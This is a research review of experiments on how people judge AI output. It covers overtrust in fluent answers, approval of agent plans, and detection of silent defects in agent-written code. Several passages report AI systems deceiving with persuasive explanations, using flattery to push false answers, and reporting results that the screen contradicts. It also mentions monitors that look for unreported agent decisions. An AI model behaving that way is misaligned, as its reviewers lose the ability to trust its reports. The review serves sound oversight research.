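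More expert programmers did not respond measurably less to comments, but this doesn't show that expertise makes no difference. The published coefficient and p-value imply that, for each one-point rise in the expertise score, the effect of comments could have fallen by as much as about 0.32 or risen by as much as about 0.29. Comments could therefore have had almost no effect on programmers one point above average, or nearly twice the average effect.

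This is not evidence of overtrust, because all the AI's solutions were correct. Comments may have helped people understand good code. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which comments made programmers faster and more accurate at comprehension tasks, but they also cite a study in which even poor comments made code seem more readable. This suggests that a comment can reassure people even when it doesn't help them understand the code. In the password change, a comment reading "links expire after one hour" could sit above the line that stores the expiry time. It might prompt a careful reviewer to look for the line that compares that time with the clock, but a hurried reviewer might read it and assume that the links do expire.

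Li and colleagues recommend that toolmakers include comments to encourage adoption. That advice makes sense for code known to be correct, but its effect on faulty code is untested. There is some cause for concern, because many people in pilot tests run before the researchers required them to attempt the puzzle first copied the AI's solution without fully understanding the question.

### Explanations and conversation

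Explanations can also make false statements more convincing. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) had people judge news headlines or trivia statements. For some, the AI said only that the statement was true or false, and for others it also gave a reason. Deceptive systems that gave explanations were more convincing than honest ones and could increase belief in misinformation. This counts as overtrust because people became more likely to accept falsehoods. However, these explanations were designed to mislead, and an agent that makes an honest mistake may explain it less persuasively.

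Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that conversations with an assistant were substantially more persuasive than bare hints such as "The correct answer is: A". Conversations include arguments and a chance to ask questions as well as fluent prose, so the comparison doesn't isolate style. Still, if the arguments mainly helped people recognise the truth, the assistant should have been more persuasive when it argued for a correct answer. It was, but only with people who were already very confident in their own answer.

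In the first of the four experiments, the researchers told the assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. On the last question, it persuaded people of false answers 82% of the time and of true ones 76% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across the project, flattery was the tactic that most often accompanied successful persuasion.

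If automation bias weakens when developers inspect a change before reading the agent's description, the reason may be that they can then weigh the description as evidence, as the confident participants could. But no one in these experiments reviewed code. Apparent evidence can also mislead. Some of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues review found that people took the mere presence of citations, or the fluent style of ChatGPT's answers, as a sign of accuracy.

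### Accuracy and confidence when the AI is wrong

Other recent experiments deliberately give people wrong answers from an AI. They show that accuracy and confidence can move in opposite directions, but they don't compare fluent with plain wording.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call adopting an AI's output with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender." They gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting answer that a little thought shows to be wrong. In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Participants didn't know that the researchers had set the chatbot to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, both confidently and with a short rationale.

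People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones that people tend to reach on their own. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. People got 46% of the puzzles right alone but only 32% when the chatbot was set to be wrong, counting puzzles on which they never opened the chat. They got 71% right when it was set to be right.

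In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether people admit that they can't tell, which matters directly to reviewers. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let people decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one study, 36% of responses were "I don't know" when no AI was available, and 6% when it was. In another, the share fell from 35% without AI to 1% when people were shown the AI's answer without asking for it.

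The table sets out accuracy and confidence in the studies that measured both. Confidence is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Study | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Confidence without AI | Confidence with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first study | 46% | 32% when the AI was wrong | 65 | 77 across right and wrong advice |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, no money at stake | 28% | 10% | 30 | 76 |
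| Marcoccia and colleagues, money at stake | 33% | 17% | 38 | 74 |
| Jones and colleagues, last question | 51% before the chat | 47% after it | 21 before the chat | 76 after it |

Some of the rise in the last row might have occurred if Jones and colleagues had only asked the same question again, because they chose the one each person had been least confident about. People in that row became much more confident and no more accurate, even though about half of them also heard an argument for the correct answer.

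Rewards and feedback help only partly. In Shaw and Nave's third study, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. Shaw and Nave changed the payment and the feedback together, so the study doesn't show which mattered. On average, confidence was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong, although the answers people were more confident in were somewhat more likely to be correct.

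When Marcoccia and colleagues paid people 10 cents for a correct answer and deducted 10 cents for a wrong one, without telling them which answers were right, people consulted the AI less and answered more accurately. But they were still far less willing to say "I don't know" than people without AI.

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, when people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted advice from a consistently helpful assistant 67% of the time and from a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, and the researchers concluded that the assistant's record made no difference. Developers get prompt feedback when an agent's code crashes, but not when they approve code with a defect that causes no visible error.

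### From short answers to long agent output

| Study | What differed in the AI's output | Included wrong items? | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Length, hedges | Yes | Answers with explanations of about 9 to 115 words |
| Kim and colleagues | Hedges | Yes | Answers to medical questions |
| Li and colleagues | Comments | No | One JavaScript function |
| *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* | Explanations, honesty | Yes | Headlines or trivia |
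| Jones and colleagues | Conversation or bare hint, accuracy | Yes | Questions with two possible answers |
| Shaw and Nave | Accuracy only | Yes | Seven short puzzles |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Whether AI was available | Yes, nearly all | Six questions about films |

Kim and colleagues' experiment with hedges is the best evidence that wording itself changes how often people accept wrong answers. The experiment on deceptive explanations shows that adding reasons can also change this, but reasons are content as well as style. Steyvers and colleagues' result on length suggests a similar effect, though it is based on people's stated confidence. Shaw and Nave clearly show overtrust, as do Marcoccia and colleagues, but neither group varied the wording, so their results can't show that fluency caused it. Li and colleagues show a change in what programmers accept, but that change may have been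 entirely reasonable.

None of these studies used long agent output. The largest piece of code was a single function, and the conversations in Jones and colleagues' first experiment lasted an average of 1.2 minutes. Fluent prose could matter more when a change runs to 600 lines, because relying on the summary saves much more work than accepting a trivia answer does. It could also matter less, because developers can run the code and often know the project, whereas most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants had little knowledge of their own to draw on. Other features of the code, such as its complexity or a label naming an AI as its author, might also matter more than confident wording.

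A direct test would give developers the same code changes, some sound and some with a planted fault, and vary only whether the agent's summary is confident or hedged. The confident wording would be causing overtrust if it led developers to approve more of the faulty changes, but saving them time if they approved more of the sound changes and no more of the faulty ones.

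## Experiments on approving an agent's plan

Unlike someone judging whether a trivia answer is true, someone who approves an agent's plan has to predict what the agent will do with it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well 248 people could do this, and whether they did better when they could edit the plan or check each action.

Participants recruited online worked through six everyday tasks with an assistant running on GPT-3.5. The bank, the airline and the repair service were simulated. For each task, the assistant wrote a numbered plan with sub-steps, then turned each main step into a single action, such as buying currency, and filled in details such as the amount.

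About half the participants could add, delete, reword or split steps before the assistant started, and the rest had to take the plan as it was. Independently of this, about half saw each action before it ran and could let it proceed, send feedback or choose a different action themselves. For the others, the assistant ran to the end without their input. These two splits produced four groups of 60 to 64 people.

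The researchers measured three things.

- Plan quality ran from 1 to 5. A plan scored 5 if it covered every requirement with all the necessary details, and 3 or 4 if a step pointed to the wrong action or had missing or wrong details. It scored 1 if it left out a requirement, and 2 if it broke the format, for example by putting two actions in one main step.
- Execution accuracy was the share of tasks that ended in the correct result. Harmless extra actions, such as an additional flight search, did not count against it.
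- Calibrated trust came from a yes-or-no question about whether carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome. An answer counted as calibrated if the person trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored less. A similar question followed about the result of the execution.

Participants were right half the time, which is how often a person who trusted every unedited plan would have been right, since three of the assistant's original plans scored 5 and three were flawed. The published figures for the 127 people who could not edit imply that they trusted about 87% of both the flawed plans and the sound ones. All the flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, which should have made participants warier of them.

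These answers are weaker evidence than real approvals. Nobody could reject a plan outright, and saying "yes" had no consequences. The scoring also compares trust with the researchers' rating of the plan rather than with what happened. The plan for paying a credit card bill lacked a step to look up the full card number, and 84% of people trusted it. But the assistant still reached the correct result 78% of the time when it ran alone, so "yes" was a fair prediction. Of the three flawed plans, only the one for a currency order failed every time nobody edited it.

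### A currency order without the sale

In that task, the customer wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars, and also to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The assistant's plan had 15 lines, which shorten to these:

1. Log in to the account
2. Conduct foreign exchange transactions
   - 2.1 Buy euros (10,000)
   - 2.2 Sell US dollars (5,000)

The plan includes both transactions with the right currencies and amounts, and the full version has a line for confirming each. But the assistant takes only one action per main step, so it logs in, buys the euros and finishes without selling any dollars. To prevent this, a participant had to split step 2 so that the sale became step 3. The interface had a button for splitting steps, and the opening tutorial had explained the one-action rule.

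Of the people who could not edit this plan, 84% trusted it. None of them got both transactions done, even if they checked every action, because nobody could add a step once execution had begun. Of those who could edit the plan, only about 12% got the correct result.

Even a reader who knows a lot about currency trading could miss this flaw, because it lies in how the assistant converts text into actions. An agent that takes as many actions as a step needs would not make the same mistake. But the password plan has a similar weakness, because a reader cannot tell from its step for adding a table that the agent is connected to the live database.

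The plan for booking a television repair failed because it ended with a superfluous step, notifying the user, for which the assistant had no matching action. In the run that He and colleagues published, the assistant submitted the repair request a second time instead. About 94% of people trusted this plan, more than trusted either of the other flawed plans.

He and colleagues suspect that people trusted flawed plans because the plans looked plausible, with a clear structure that covered most of each request. That fits the experiments on fluent wording, but the study had no untidy plans for comparison, so it can't show that tidiness caused the trust.

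### When people edit the plan

Editing did not make people more critical, although the researchers had expected it to, as debugging a program might. Calibrated trust in the plan stayed at about 50% in all four groups, and on the alarm-clock task it was lower among people who could edit.

The table shows how often each group got the correct result. The trust column combines the two groups that could not edit, and its values are calculated from rounded published figures.

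| Task | Original plan | Trusted it unedited | Correct: no involvement | Correct: checked actions | Correct: edited plan | Correct: did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency order | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm clock | Sound | 95% | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
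| Return flights | Sound | 86% | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 87% | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing helped with the currency order, where the plan needed one specific repair, but it often made other plans worse. Average plan quality fell slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7, and it fell on all three tasks whose plans had been sound. Part of that fall was unavoidable, because a plan that already has the top score cannot improve. Success rates are stronger evidence of the damage. When the assistant ran alone on the alarm-clock task, it succeeded 95% of the time with the original plan and 75% of the time after people had been able to edit it.

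Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They used the delete button 394 times, the add button 183 times and the split button 126 times. Some may have felt they were supposed to change something. Others may have removed lines that looked redundant but held details the assistant needed. One participant complained that the plans were "far, far too detailed".

People who edited the plans were also less confident in them than people who only received them, and reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration. So editing didn't give them a false sense of security, but it didn't help them tell which plans to doubt either.

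### Explanations and second drafts

People can do better than this when they can trace every step. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, had 30 people judge plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers. A few rules govern everything the robot can do, so a patient reader can work out where each ball ends up. Half of the plans from OpenAI's GPT-4o were wrong, the same proportion as in He and colleagues' study, but people judged 76% of them correctly before learning whether they worked. Participants also had more reason to judge carefully, because they earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones, while He and colleagues paid bonuses only for good plans and correct results.

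Each person judged two plans from each of four planners. One was a conventional search program that always found a correct plan. The others were GPT-4o alone, GPT-4o with an explanation of each plan, and GPT-4o with a chance to have the plan revised.

With explanations, people judged 88% of plans correctly, a statistically significant improvement on 76%, while their trust in the planner barely changed. But each explanation included the verdict, for example that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4, and participants read it before accepting or rejecting the plan. With GPT-4o alone, they had to decide before they learned the outcome. The experiment therefore shows the value of an accurate outside check more than the value of an explanation, and an agent that misses a flaw in its own plan can't supply such an explanation. Even with the check, people misjudged about one plan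 in eight.

Trust mostly followed correctness. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their trust in the search program 5.7 and in GPT-4o 4.0 before they saw whether the current plan worked. They also judged more of the search program's plans correctly, but that is weak evidence of their skill, because someone who accepted every plan would have scored 100% with a planner that is always right and 50% with one that is right half the time.

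To have a plan revised, participants chose one of two lines, and GPT-4o rewrote everything from that line on, though the new version could still be wrong. People then judged 69% of plans correctly, compared with 76% for GPT-4o alone, and their final trust was 4.5 rather than 3.9. Neither difference was statistically significant, as might be expected with 30 people and two plans each. Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed a revised plan was correct and read it less critically.

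Developers face a similar situation when they send a plan back in Claude Code's plan mode and receive a new draft. If the suggestion is right, a developer who asked for the reset links to be single-use might check the new draft for that change and overlook that it still leaves out the staff login system.

### Faults that enter after approval

In the task of planning a trip to Japan, even a perfect judge of plans could not have spotted the problem by reviewing the plan, which was sound. The plan was to draw up itineraries, ask the user to choose one, and then book hotels. But at the second step the assistant chose an itinerary itself, usually one that did not match the request, and the hotel booking then followed the wrong route. Without user involvement, the task succeeded 6% of the time.

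A primer from Data & Society (2026) calls this problem the "goal-plan-execution gap". An agent can misread the user's goal when it writes the plan and make new mistakes when it turns the plan into actions. He and colleagues found that 235 of the 717 cases with a top-scoring plan (33%) still ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of the failures, the assistant chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, and in nearly half it failed to produce a valid action. It chose the wrong kind of action in under 3%.

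The 33% shouldn't be taken as a general failure rate for sound plans, because the trip to Japan accounts for more than four in five of these failures among people who could not edit, and GPT-3.5 is much weaker than current models. But the figure does show that a good plan can still fail because of one wrong choice later on.

Checking each action raised the success rate on the trip task from 6% to 23% when people used the original plan, and from 3% to 22% when they could edit it. This was the only one of the six tasks in which checking actions made a statistically significant difference. The rise from 6% to 23% still implies that people corrected fewer than one in five of the runs that would otherwise have failed. Most of them let the wrong itinerary through, although they could have compared it with the request.

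He and colleagues conclude that involvement during execution brings more consistent benefits than involvement in planning. Their results support a modest version of that claim. With unedited plans, checking actions barely changed average accuracy (54% without it, 53% with it), because small losses on tasks the assistant already did well offset the gain on the trip task. People who checked actions were also no better at judging whether the final result was correct. Those with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at this, though the correlation was weak (−0.2).

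Someone who reviewed only the plan would miss some mistakes made during execution. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent reported a final answer that the web page in front of it contradicted. In one, the page still showed a pending status. In both runs, the agent did not check the result of its actions. Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) write in *Plover* that changing page layouts and unexpected dialog boxes can also lead an agent away from what the user wanted.

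An agent may also make decisions that the plan left open and never mention them. While coding the password reset, it might decide whether resetting the password logs the customer out on other devices. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitors can find both these unreported decisions in the record of a long run and the evidence a user needs to verify them.

Approving plans can still be useful if it reduces later problems. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies for supervising agents that operate a computer on the user's behalf. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was engaged. Forty-eight people tried them on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but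 people's success at stopping such actions once they were visible did not improve as much.

A plan can make users safer without making them better at catching problems. Suppose an agent takes 10 problematic actions in 100 tasks and the user stops 30% of them, so 7 go through. If a plan halves the number of problematic actions and the user still stops 30%, only 3.5 go through on average. Park and colleagues found from online discussions that developers coped with the demands of supervision partly by concentrating their effort on planning. The experimental result gives some support to that approach, but not to relying on the same developers to notice what goes wrong afterwards.

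He et al. found no such benefit from letting people edit plans, but the two results need not conflict. The assistant in their study worked from a plan in all four groups, so if writing a plan first keeps an agent on course, every group would have had that advantage.

In interviews and comments, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that people needed to recognise that a risky moment called for their judgement, as well as have the controls to intervene. That may explain why so many people approved the wrong itinerary. A request to select "route-1" looks like a formality and doesn't show that the whole trip depends on the answer.

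A tool might make such moments easier to recognise by involving people in each decision. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* tested one, called Pista, with 16 people who also used an ordinary agent for comparison. By taking part during the work, they found errors that a review of the finished work would have missed. Its conclusion is that oversight needs active participation rather than better review at the end. That seems too strong, given the small number of participants and how many people let the wrong itinerary through in He and colleagues' larger study. Taking part gives people a chance to catch errors, but they can still miss them.

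### Whether longer plans get less scrutiny

None of these experiments varied the length of a plan while keeping everything else the same. In the study by He and colleagues, the original plans ran from 12 to 18 lines. The longest, for the television repair, was also the flawed plan that most people trusted, but it differed from the others in its task and its fault. Chen, Yang and colleagues kept their plans similar in length. Any claim that people check long plans less carefully is therefore an inference, mainly from research on other kinds of text and on sustained attention.

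Longer plans could let more faults through even if people read every line with the same care. Suppose each of a plan's n steps has an independent chance q of being faulty, and the reader catches a share c of the faulty steps. Then

chance that at least one fault gets through = 1 − (1 − q(1 − c))ⁿ

If 2% of steps are faulty and the reader catches half of the faults, at least one fault gets through in about 10% of 10-step plans and 33% of 40-step plans. If the reader catches only a quarter of the faults in the longer plans, the figure rises to 45%. Only the increase from 33% to 45% would come from reduced scrutiny, but a count of bad approvals in real use would combine it with the effect of plan length.

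A longer plan can also help people find flaws because it has room for more detail. A twenty-line plan for the password reset might state that used links keep working, which would let the developer object. He et al. see the same trade-off, since details help people find flaws but take effort to read. To measure the effect of length itself, an experimenter could plant the same fault in plans of 10, 20 and 40 lines, mix them with sound plans of the same lengths, and compare how often people reject the faulty and sound plans at each length.

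## Experiments on finding hidden defects in agent-written code

Even when a developer has checked the plan carefully, someone still has to check the code. The missing expiry check in the password example is a silent defect in the code. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people find such defects while working with a coding agent. Thirty-six people each faced two silent defects, and they found and fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 cases with a recorded outcome (39%). When they missed a defect, they were usually confident about the code.

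The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, eight of them students. People said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time, or when the AI had been doing well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another pointed out that people can be as inattentive in a long exchange with an agent as in a short one if they only type "yes", "no" or "fix this". Some relaxed on purpose, while others realised they had relaxed only after something went wrong. One became careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Interviews can't reveal lapses that nobody noticed, so the researchers then ran an experiment using faults they had planted.

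### Six functions, two of them silently wrong

The participants were 19 to 35 years old and all knew some Python. Six rated themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Each used an agent to write six short functions that a gym's software might need. The agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. Before handing over a function, they had to pass automatic checks whose contents they could not see. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

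Each participant worked with six functions written by the agent. Two were correct, two failed visibly and included a comment explaining the problem, and two passed the checks but broke a requirement. Participants completed a round of three tasks with one function of each kind, saw how their solutions had done, and then completed a second round with one of each kind.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (1–5) |
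|---|---|---|---|
| Room conflicts | Merges two classes when one starts just as the other ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Drops a member from the second class they attend | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
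| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Success rates for the six faults ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate of 39% does not describe silent defects in general. A different set of faults could easily have produced a much higher or lower rate. The hardest fault was a one-character error in the code for room conflicts, which used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than".

### Where checking broke down

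In the billing task, the agent had to write a function that calculates each member's total. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges don't affect it. The agent's code ignored refunds, as if they were cancelled charges. With invented amounts, three possible tests would give the following results.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
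| Approved charges of $50 and $30 | $80 | $80 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a cancelled one of $30 | $50 | $50 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

Only the refund test exposes the fault. Rerunning the example that came with the task, or asking the agent to "check the code", may not expose it. The code also gives the right answer in the cancelled-charge test, even though that test covers a real requirement. A participant who relied on testing had to think of testing a refund separately, work out that the total should be zero, notice that it wasn't, correct the code and rerun the test. Participants could also find the fault by reading the code. Most found it on this task, perhaps because nearly everyone knows what a refund should do.

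Dissanayake and colleagues traced all 71 attempts at silent defects through these steps.

| How the attempt ended | Number |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Added only generic checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Examined a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |
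| Fixed the fault after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed it some other way | 2 |

Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 attempts, so telling them to check the code would have been redundant for most of them. Of the 43 misses, 29 happened because the participant never examined any particular requirement. In nine others, the participant produced evidence of the fault but still missed it. The counts depend partly on judgement about which checks are generic. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the participants' messages and test code and agreed with the first 75% of the time.

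Some participants left the checking to the agent. One pasted in the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases, the unusual inputs on which code often fails. Another had the agent write tests and then ran them. Such tests can be useful, but the person still has to know which requirements they leave out. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether capital letters made a difference, tried it, and found that the code failed. A review by another AI tool can also narrow the search. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with planted faults. Those who had an automated review tended to look at the parts of the code it flagged.

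### Accepting a fault is quicker than finding it

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the defect as well as finding it, so the difference doesn't show that another five minutes of checking would have been enough. Of the six tasks, Billing had the highest success rate even though it had the shortest average time (6.1 minutes).

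*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because its participants only gave verdicts and didn't repair anything. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers hope that developers could review these short statements instead of all the code an AI writes. Kaufman and Murali showed 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, up to ten functions each. Every function came with an AI-written assertion, and half of the assertions were wrong.

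People took 123 seconds on average to correctly reject a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one. With correct assertions, they took about as long whether their verdict was right (103 seconds) or wrong (108). So finding a fault takes extra time, but people may spend that time because they already suspect a fault. Kaufman and Murali also asked ten people to think aloud as they judged assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where people thought an assertion was wrong, they worked through an example that would break it, and in 14 of those 18 they did so to confirm a doubt they already had. Reviewers who have no doubts may never look for such an example, even if they have plenty of time.

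The experiment also measured false alarms, which Dissanayake and colleagues don't report. Participants rejected 49% of the wrong assertions and 26% of the correct ones. Since they saw equal numbers of each, about 41% of the assertions they accepted were wrong:

share of accepted assertions that are wrong = 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.74) ≈ 0.41

Half were wrong before anyone looked, so the review removed rather little of the problem.

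Some mistakes were very hard to spot. One function returns the numbers that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the correct answer is just 1. The faulty assertion compared that answer with a list that still contained the repeated 1, so it would have raised an error about a correct result. Only 10% of participants recognised this assertion as wrong, while 92% recognised the correct one for the same function as right. Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may lean towards accepting what an AI writes, or that it may be harder to see that a logical statement is wrong than to see that it is right. The experiment can't separate these explanations because participants judged only AI-written assertions.

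Participants' comments while thinking aloud give some support to the idea that finding faults is the harder job. People did well when they could compare the assertion with the function's description one condition at a time, which made a missing requirement, such as a check that all the inputs are whole numbers, easy to notice. They had more trouble when each part looked right but the parts worked together incorrectly. The missing expiry check in the password code falls between these cases because the code stores an expiry time that a reviewer could match to the requirement.

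Written explanations didn't help overall. Li and colleagues' earlier experiment on code comments used only correct solutions, but Kaufman and Murali also added comments to wrong assertions. Even comments that described the assertion exactly did not significantly improve people's judgements. People who read comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions were less accurate than people who read exact comments, and more confident than people who had no comment (4.25 against 3.99 on a scale from 0 to 5).

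### Confidence and skill

In 34 of the 43 misses in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly lower when they missed a defect than when they fixed it, at 4.12 versus 4.30 in the first round and 3.94 versus 4.22 in the second. Overall confidence hardly fell between rounds, even though participants had seen their first-round results by the second. Kaufman and Murali found equally flat ratings, at about 4 out of 5 whether people were right or wrong, so a team leader would learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

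Asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked might be slightly more useful. Sixteen of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated the thoroughness of their checking 0.93 points higher out of 5 for the defect they fixed. These ratings can only be compared within one person, because some people give high ratings whatever they do. Participants also gave the ratings after the task, when those who had just found a bug had good reason to feel thorough.

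Before coding agents were common, Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people programming tasks that involved security and let some of them use an AI assistant. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. However, they were writing code with help, which is a different job from reviewing finished code.

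Programming skill seemed to matter in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Beginners were not correspondingly less confident. People who often gave multi-step tasks to agents did no better than people who rarely did, so people don't appear to learn to check agents' work by delegating more often.

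The evidence on skill is thin, however. The sample included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the correlation just reached statistical significance (p = 0.041). Kaufman and Murali had more than twice as many participants and found that neither general experience nor Python expertise predicted accuracy. The tasks may explain the difference, since designing a test and repairing a function draw on programming skill more directly than giving a yes-or-no verdict on one line. Still, it would be unwise to assume that senior reviewers will catch the defects that junior reviewers miss.

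### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it, so overall the failure appeared to make no difference. The experience of the interviewee who grew careful after discovering a made-up article had suggested that an obvious mistake might make people look harder at what comes next.

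The researchers then divided the later ones by what came immediately before. When the silent defect followed directly after the visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When they had worked on one correct function in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The high and low rates average out at 13 of 35, or 37%, which is why the overall comparison showed nothing. (The published 40% would be 14 of 35, so the paper's figures disagree by one case.)

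Dissanayake and colleagues cautiously suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful and that a single success may be enough to make them complacent again. That would fit the older research on complacency, but it doesn't explain the size of the drop. If the effect of the failure had worn off, people should have gone back to fixing about 39% of the defects, as they did before the failure, but they fixed only 9%. One success would have had to leave them less careful than if the failure had never happened. Also, 12 of 24 is not reliably higher than 39%, so most of the contrast comes from the 9% figure, which is based on six people.

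The 95% confidence interval is about 0.2% to 41% for 1 success in 11 tasks, and about 29% to 71% for 12 in 24. Both intervals are too narrow because the calculation treats tasks as independent, when most people contributed two. Two more successes in the smaller group would have tripled its rate to 27%. A test that compared participants instead of tasks gave p = 0.046, and the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. But the researchers could have divided the data in other ways, and they call the result suggestive.

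The comparison also doesn't fully separate "before" from "after". By the second round, everyone had met a visible failure in the first and had seen their results. If both of a person's rounds began with a silent defect and ended with a visible failure, they met the second silent defect soon after the first round's failure, but it still counts as "before".

The larger change was between rounds. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks (92% and 91%), but they recognised the fault in 54% of attempts, up from 31%. The improvement over this short session may have happened because participants had seen which of their solutions were wrong, which developers seldom find out about code they have just approved. One participant said that failing a task had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

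### Complex code and AI labels

Developers usually know when an agent wrote the code they are reviewing, which could make them more suspicious or more trusting. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested this with 385 participants in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. Each participant reviewed a code change that included a suggested revision, a small edit offered in reply to a reviewer's comment. Platforms such as GitHub let developers accept such an edit with one click. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the suggestion was labeled as human or AI. Only some of the suggestions were correct.

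People accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, though a small effect remains possible, and there was no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity. Singh and colleagues had expected complexity to matter because it leaves reviewers less able to work out the answer themselves and so more inclined to accept the one offered. If that explanation is right, people defer most when they are least able to check the code, and a one-click button makes deferring very easy.

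Labelling code as AI-written seems to make reviewers look at it for longer. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an AI tool. Reviewers' eyes rested longer on the labelled passages, by up to 60% for more complex code. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, stayed much the same. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score whether anyone found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

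An earlier experiment did find a benefit from telling reviewers that code was AI-written. Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 28 students who were checking and repairing such code. According to Khojah and colleagues, students who knew the code's origin searched more and moved their gaze between code and comments more often. Rahman and colleagues add that these students also performed better in some respects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that participants who weren't told were unreliable at recognising machine-written code. A label therefore gives reviewers information they can't reliably work out for themselves, even if it doesn't show what is wrong with the code.

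More suspicion doesn't always lead reviewers to look where the defect is. Khojah and colleagues describe an experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers who believed a machine had written a patch shifted their gaze from the code to the tests, though they would need to look at the code to find a silent defect. Huang and colleagues (2020) found that 37 students accepted pull requests somewhat less often when they were labeled as machine-written. Rahman and colleagues call the effect small and note that it concerned an older repair tool rather than a modern agent.

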